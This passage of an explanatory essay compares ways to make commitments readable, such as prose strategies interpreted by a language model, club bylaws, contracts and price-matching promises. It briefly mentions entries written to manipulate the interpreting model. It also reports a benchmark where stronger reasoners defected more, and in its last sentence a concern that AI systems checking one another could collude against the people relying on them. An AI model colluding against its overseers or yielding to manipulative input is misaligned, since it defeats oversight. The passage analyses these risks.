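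However, writing strategies in prose creates a new way to cheat. A commenter on the post predicted that the most successful entries would be texts that manipulate the model into favouring them, regardless of the opposing strategy. The author's answer is to review the entries by hand and reject clear attempts at this. Programs can similarly attack a simulator by altering its variables, but it is easier for an organiser to isolate running code than for a model to ignore part of its input.

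The commitment also becomes less definite. If Bill's strategy is to share with "fair" players, who counts as fair may depend on which model interprets the strategy, so both players have to trust the model as well as the text.

A model that interprets programs better does not necessarily cooperate more. The paper mentions a 2026 benchmark in which language models that reasoned better also defected more readily in one-shot games. The models in that benchmark chose their own strategies, whereas the model in the dictator game is supposed to carry out someone else's.

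### Bylaws, contracts and other published rules

Company bylaws and governmental constitutions are the nearest thing most people have to readable code, but they meet the three requirements only in part.

Two clubs that publish their lending rules can easily read each other's, but each club's rules are applied by a committee, which may ignore them when lending becomes inconvenient. This is less likely if members can complain to a court or vote the committee out. Like the language model in the dictator game, the committee or the court has to decide what the words mean. The other club therefore needs to know how the committee and the court have applied the rules before, which is evidence about reputation as much as about the text.

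Amendment rules give some protection against later changes. If a club can change its bylaws only by a two-thirds vote after a month's notice, the other club has a month to respond. The notice period protects the other club only if it is longer than the exchange. A club that has already borrowed a tent for the summer can give notice in June and refuse to lend its own tent in August.

A contract secures cooperation by changing the payoffs, like the deposits that Bill and Rose could leave with a friend. If a court will make Bill pay enough for keeping his cap after Rose gives hers, she doesn't need to predict his behaviour from any text. But the court must find out afterwards who defected, whereas the reader of a program has to understand it beforehand. Contracts therefore suit people whose actions leave evidence but whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

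Some published policies come closer to a conditional program. When two shops each promise to match the other's prices, neither gains many customers by undercutting, because the other's price falls too. Customers have an incentive to enforce the promise, and it is short enough for anyone to understand. But the promise responds to the rival's price, which everyone can observe, and not to the rival's policy, so neither shop has to solve the problem of two programs predicting each other. Price matching can also keep prices high, so customers pay more. Duclaux and colleagues similarly worry that if AI systems assigned to check one another can read each other well enough to cooperate, they may cooperate against the people relying on the checks.
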